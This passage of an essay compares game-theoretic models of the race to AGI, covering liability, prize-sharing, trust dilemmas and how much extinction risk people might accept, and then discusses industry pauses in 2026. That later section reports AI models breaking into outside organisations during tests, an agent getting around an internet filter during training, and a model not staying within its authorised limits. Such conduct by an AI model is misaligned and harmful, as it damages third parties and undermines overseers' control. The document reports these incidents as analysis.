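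Under this rule, the leader can still deploy when it expects to lose by doing so. With a prize of 24 and a liability of 20, it expects to lose 4 by leading and 5 by following. The liability protects the two countries as a pair but does not eliminate the suicide region as Tan first defined it. In Tan's equation, the developer pays the liability only if deployment goes wrong, but it would forfeit the proposed deposit either way. If forfeiture were certain, a deposit of 10 would have the same effect as a liability of 20. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin and sees the scheme as most useful for disasters that people survive.

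The second remedy is to promise the follower a share of the prize. The share that postpones the race to the same point is

S = (1 − q)D / (I + 2(1 − q)D)

which is 5/11 in the example, or about 45 per cent. The leader breaks even at a prize of 22, so this remedy does remove the private loss. But it depends on the follower trusting the winner to pay, which is hard to believe of a rival that AGI has just made militarily dominant.

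### Whether the rival will go ahead anyway

Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a government that holds its fire survives, so the fear of destruction still weighs against striking. Tan's threshold for a nuclear first strike is the leader's threshold for a net gain with S set to zero. The contrast comes entirely from assuming that an AI rival will deploy if the other side waits.

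Suppose instead that a country thinks there is a chance h that its rival will hold back too, in which case nobody deploys and nobody gains or loses. With S = 0, waiting is then the better choice if

h > (qV − I) / ((1 − q)D)

With a prize of 6 and a disaster of size D = 10, the country should wait if it thinks its rival is more than 40 per cent likely to show restraint. If D is 100, the threshold falls to 4 per cent. A larger disaster therefore makes waiting more attractive when the rival's behaviour is uncertain.

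*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the other has a chance x, below one half, of coming first. If either accelerates, both lose c. A country that accelerates while its rival keeps to the baseline therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the gain is 24. Neither country then wants to be the first to accelerate if c is 40, but mutual restraint breaks down if c is 10.

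Mutual acceleration is also stable, however large c is. A country whose rival is accelerating bears c whatever it does, so c cancels out of its decision, as it does in Tan's model. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the situation before a race begins, while he describes a race already under way. His description may fit the present, but it assumes that countries can't move from the bad outcome to the good one.

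Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this kind of situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would cooperate if it were confident that the other would. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates the level of risk at which a prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. If extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone stops being attractive once the risk of extinction passes 1 in 10. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 in 100. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect the threshold, but it does affect how much trust each side needs.

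### Close races and hidden models

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion for countries of unequal strength. As the cost of losing control rises, pausing becomes each country's own best choice, but racing persists when the two are nearly level and a little haste could decide the winner. In some cases the leader pauses and the other races to catch up. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligent AI. The paper cites polls and expert statements as evidence that people increasingly fear losing control, but these do not show that governments would give up an advantage because of that fear.

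In these models each side makes a single choice, whereas real developers can speed up, slow down and watch each other as they go. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, so a leader that pauses reduces the danger for both. In one of their numerical examples, racing is the only stable outcome if the rate of disaster is below 0.5 per unit of time. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and keeping pace with safety research are stable. Above 1, racing by both firms is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

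That is the reverse of Tan's result because the two models make different assumptions about what waiting achieves. In Tan's model, if one side waits, its rival deploys an equally dangerous system, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, a laggard needs time to catch up, and safety improves in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion is less hopeful when firms keep their best models private, because a firm that cheats can then build a longer lead before its rival notices. At moderate levels of risk, restraint then lasts only if models become public soon enough. Tan also thinks that a leader who can verify that its rival is far behind would slow down, but he expects a final sprint if the laggard sees that the leader is about to win.

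Competition can lead developers to take risks even when they would bear the harm themselves. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model developers who can skip safety work to go faster, at the risk of a setback that wipes out their own gains. If skipping it makes them 1.5 times as fast, they would all do better by being safe once the chance of a setback passes 33 per cent. But developers who copy whichever strategy seems more successful keep skipping it until that chance passes 78 per cent, because an unsafe developer who meets a safe one wins the whole prize. Han and colleagues report much the same pattern when the participants share the setback. The developers in the model lose only their winnings, so the percentages don't apply to a risk of death.

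*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that accumulating existential risks could create conditions for cooperation. Most of the differences between these models' results depend on what a government or company believes about its rival, and none of the models can show what real ones believe.

### How much risk a selfish person might accept

Even without a rival, someone who thinks only of himself might accept a large risk of extinction if the rewards were big enough. In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2024) asks when society should continue or stop rapid AI progress. In his model, AI speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

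The risk a person will accept from AI depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value to him. Suppose he values a year of life at six times what he now spends in a year, and AI will either kill him or make him ten times richer. If every doubling of his income adds the same amount of satisfaction, he will accept a risk of death of up to 28 per cent. If each doubling adds only half as much as the last, he will accept up to 13 per cent, and he would refuse a risk above one in seven however rich AI could make him.

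The prospect of longer life changes the answer more than money does. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them an average of 1,400 more years. On these assumptions, launching it immediately raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. If people valued each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, the 97 per cent limit would drop to about 44 per cent.

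These limits come from comparing a launch now with never launching. Waiting for safety research to improve is often a better option. A person with 40 years left to live has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in any year, so on Bostrom's assumptions a year's delay is worth it if it raises the chance of a safe launch from 80 to more than 82 per cent. Someone with ten years left would want it to reach about 88 per cent. Bostrom suggests moving quickly until AGI is nearly ready, then pausing briefly before full deployment.

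Bostrom's calculation counts only people already alive. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* estimates that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles, presumably because they give no weight to future generations. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's figures are still useful for predicting behaviour, because they suggest that fear of death alone might not stop someone who expected AI to save him from ageing.

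### Pauses and pledges in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is close to what the race models predict, since a company can pause without being overtaken only if it has a long lead.

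Several companies nevertheless stopped some of their work that summer, after their models had broken into outside organisations during tests. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended some riskier training for several weeks.

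On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, asking the US government to back an international effort to build the tools that pacing would need. Those tools would presumably include ways to verify what rivals are doing, and in most of the models restraint depends on such verification. The only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised to match that, but neither promised to slow down if the other did not.

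After a further incident in which an agent got around an internet filter during training, OpenAI said it was pausing other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

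Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, though he pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. President Trump vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. That same day he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

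OpenAI's pauses count against the strongest reading of Tan's model, in which no competitor ever stops on its own. Tan also predicted that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not decisively change the race. The break-ins did change companies' behavior, but the first pause lasted only two weeks. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may also have been a smaller sacrifice than it seems, because OpenAI had started selling GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier.

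### Fear, liability or concern for others

These pauses don't show that anyone was afraid of dying. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model stand to lose only future profit in a disaster, yet they still slow down when the risk is high. A company might also hold back a model that ignores its limits to avoid angry customers, lawsuits and regulatory action. OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer pauses followed break-ins that had already embarrassed them, so concern about reputation and liability is at least as plausible a motive as fear. Profit could also motivate calls for government action. Fudenberg and Koh note critics' warnings that intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

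McGuirk and colleagues isolated the effect of personal exposure among American legislators by comparing those with draft-age sons to those with draft-age daughters. Nobody can make a similar comparison for human extinction, since it would kill all executives and their children. If executives cared only about their own survival and expected AI to extend their lives, the older ones should be in more of a hurry. But comparing them by age is a weak substitute, because only a handful of people run the leading companies and they differ in many other ways.

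The size of the risk that makes someone stop is more informative about their reasons. According to the LessWrong essay, Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. On Bostrom's figures, a selfish person who believed in the medical benefits would accept a much higher risk rather than give up AI altogether. An executive who abandoned AI for good over a 10 per cent risk would therefore probably be thinking of other people or doubting the benefits. A call to slow down is harder to interpret, because a selfish person would also wait a year if the delay made a launch noticeably safer.

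Fear of liability can't motivate a precaution against extinction itself, because nobody would be left to sue. It can still motivate a precaution that happens to reduce that risk, such as keeping an unreliable agent off the market. The motives of the September letter's signatories who don't work for AI companies are easier to interpret, since they face no lawsuits over the models and have no product to protect. They could still have signed for their own sake, for their families or for strangers.
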